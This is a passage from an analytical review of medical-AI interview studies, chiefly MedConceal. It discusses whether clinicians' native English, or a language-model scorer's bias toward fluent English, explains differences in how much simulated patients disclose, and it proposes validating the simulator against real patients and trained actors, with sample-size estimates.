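*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* also tested its interviewing system on both kinds of patient, and the results look more encouraging. With 81 simulated patients, the full system named the exact diagnosis first in 60.5% of cases, compared with 51.9% for a simply prompted model. With 101 human volunteers, its judgment of whether the interview supported any diagnosis matched the psychologists' in 79.6% of cases, compared with 65.4%. The full system did better both times, but the tests measured different things, and with about 50 volunteers per system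 the second difference could be due to chance.

### Clinicians' first language

In *MedConceal*, simulated patients disclosed far more to clinicians whose first language was English, although all the clinicians had passed a fluency screen. This difference may reflect the simulated patient more than the clinicians.

| | Native English speakers | Other clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal rate, first task | 0.688 | 0.504 |
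| Fine-grained F1, first task | 0.528 | 0.522 |
| Coarse F1, first task | 0.563 | 0.579 |
| Reveal rate, intervention | 0.529 | 0.470 |
| Success, intervention | 0.482 | 0.405 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Han and colleagues call it a "language-linked elicitation difference" that deserves more study.

The native speakers may have interviewed better. They could phrase a delicate question more easily, and they probably typed faster, which would have helped under the ten-minute limit. The groups must also differ in where they trained and where they work, and medical schools vary in how much they teach communication.

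The other explanation is that the scoring favours fluent English, since the record depends on how a language model rates the clinician's words. "You have money problem for the medicine?" and "I wonder if it's been hard to keep up with the cost" are the same question, and a real patient might answer either, but the first probably scores lower on several of the ten signals.

The equal F1 scores seem to favour this second explanation, because native speakers should have written better reports if they had really heard a third more concerns. But clinicians in general reported fewer concerns than their patients revealed, so the native speakers may have heard more without reporting more. The intervention task doesn't settle the question either. The overall averages imply that native speakers conducted only about 90 of the 300 interviews, so by a rough calculation the true difference in reveal rate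 on that task could be from −0.07 to 0.18. That range includes both no difference and one as large as in the first task.

An inexpensive test could distinguish between the explanations. An editor would correct the English in a sample of turns by non-native speakers without changing what they ask, and the software would score both versions. If the corrected turns elicited many more concerns, the scores would depend partly on how polished the English is. Annotators who have not seen the record could also read the patients' replies in both groups and count the concerns the patients state.

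The answer affects the comparison with AI systems, which write fluent English. In eight-turn interviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reveal rate of 0.522, above the non-native speakers and well below the native speakers. With a different mix of clinicians, Han and colleagues could have found a large human lead or none. If polished English explains the gap between native and non-native speakers, the AI systems had an advantage over most of the clinicians that might not help with real patients.

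### Testing the simulation against people

Han and colleagues recommend two kinds of study next, one with patients who confirm their own concerns and one with trained standardised patients. Neither can replace the other. In particular, standardised patients are actors, so they can't confirm that real patients hide these concerns.

For the first, a researcher would ask each patient privately, before the appointment, to list their concerns and mark any they don't plan to mention. A doctor or an AI system would then conduct the interview without seeing the list. Afterwards, the patient would mark which concerns they had disclosed and explain what made them speak or keep quiet. Barry and colleagues' interviews before and after consultations are a model for this.

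The lists could also test the simulator directly. Evaluators would write a simulated copy of each person from their list and have the same AI system interview both. If the people revealed 30% of their marked concerns and the copies revealed 55%, the copies would be too forthcoming. If GPT-5.2 drew out more concerns than Claude from the people but fewer from the copies, even the simulator's ranking of the two systems would be wrong.

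Writing a worry down may prompt a patient to mention it. To measure this, the researcher could ask a random half of the patients for their lists of concerns only after the visit, though those patients might forget or revise what they had meant to say. Some patients will also keep a concern from the researcher. And if a patient privately reports something dangerous, such as a plan to harm himself, the researcher can't stay silent for the sake of the experiment.

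A study with actors avoids most of these problems, and researchers already run such studies with medical AI. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), 15 professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios after practising on 20 others. For *MedConceal*, an actor would learn Mr Hale's profile, including his worry about cost, and decide after each of the doctor's turns whether Mr Hale would now talk about it. The psychiatrists who played patients for Schmidgall and colleagues made similar decisions. Evaluators could compare the actor's decisions with the simulator's, turn by turn. Two actors should play each case, because evaluators can't expect the simulator to agree with actors more than the actors agree with each other.

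Some evidence suggests that people imitate patients better than language models do. *The Average Patient* used data from 39 uninjured students asked to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. They answered "not at all" on a trauma questionnaire 90% as often as injured students with the same total score, whereas no model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often. Faking symptoms on a form is easier than holding back a secret in conversation, so actors would still need training and a clear account of why the patient is reluctant.

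For the study, 60 of the 300 cases would be enough to check whether actors also disclose far less to GPT-5.2 than to Claude, a gap of 0.275 in the simulation. In the intervention task, the interval around a difference in reveal rates was about ±0.07 with 300 cases, which suggests about ±0.16 with 60. Checking the clinicians' lead of 0.036 over Claude would take more than 1,000 cases.
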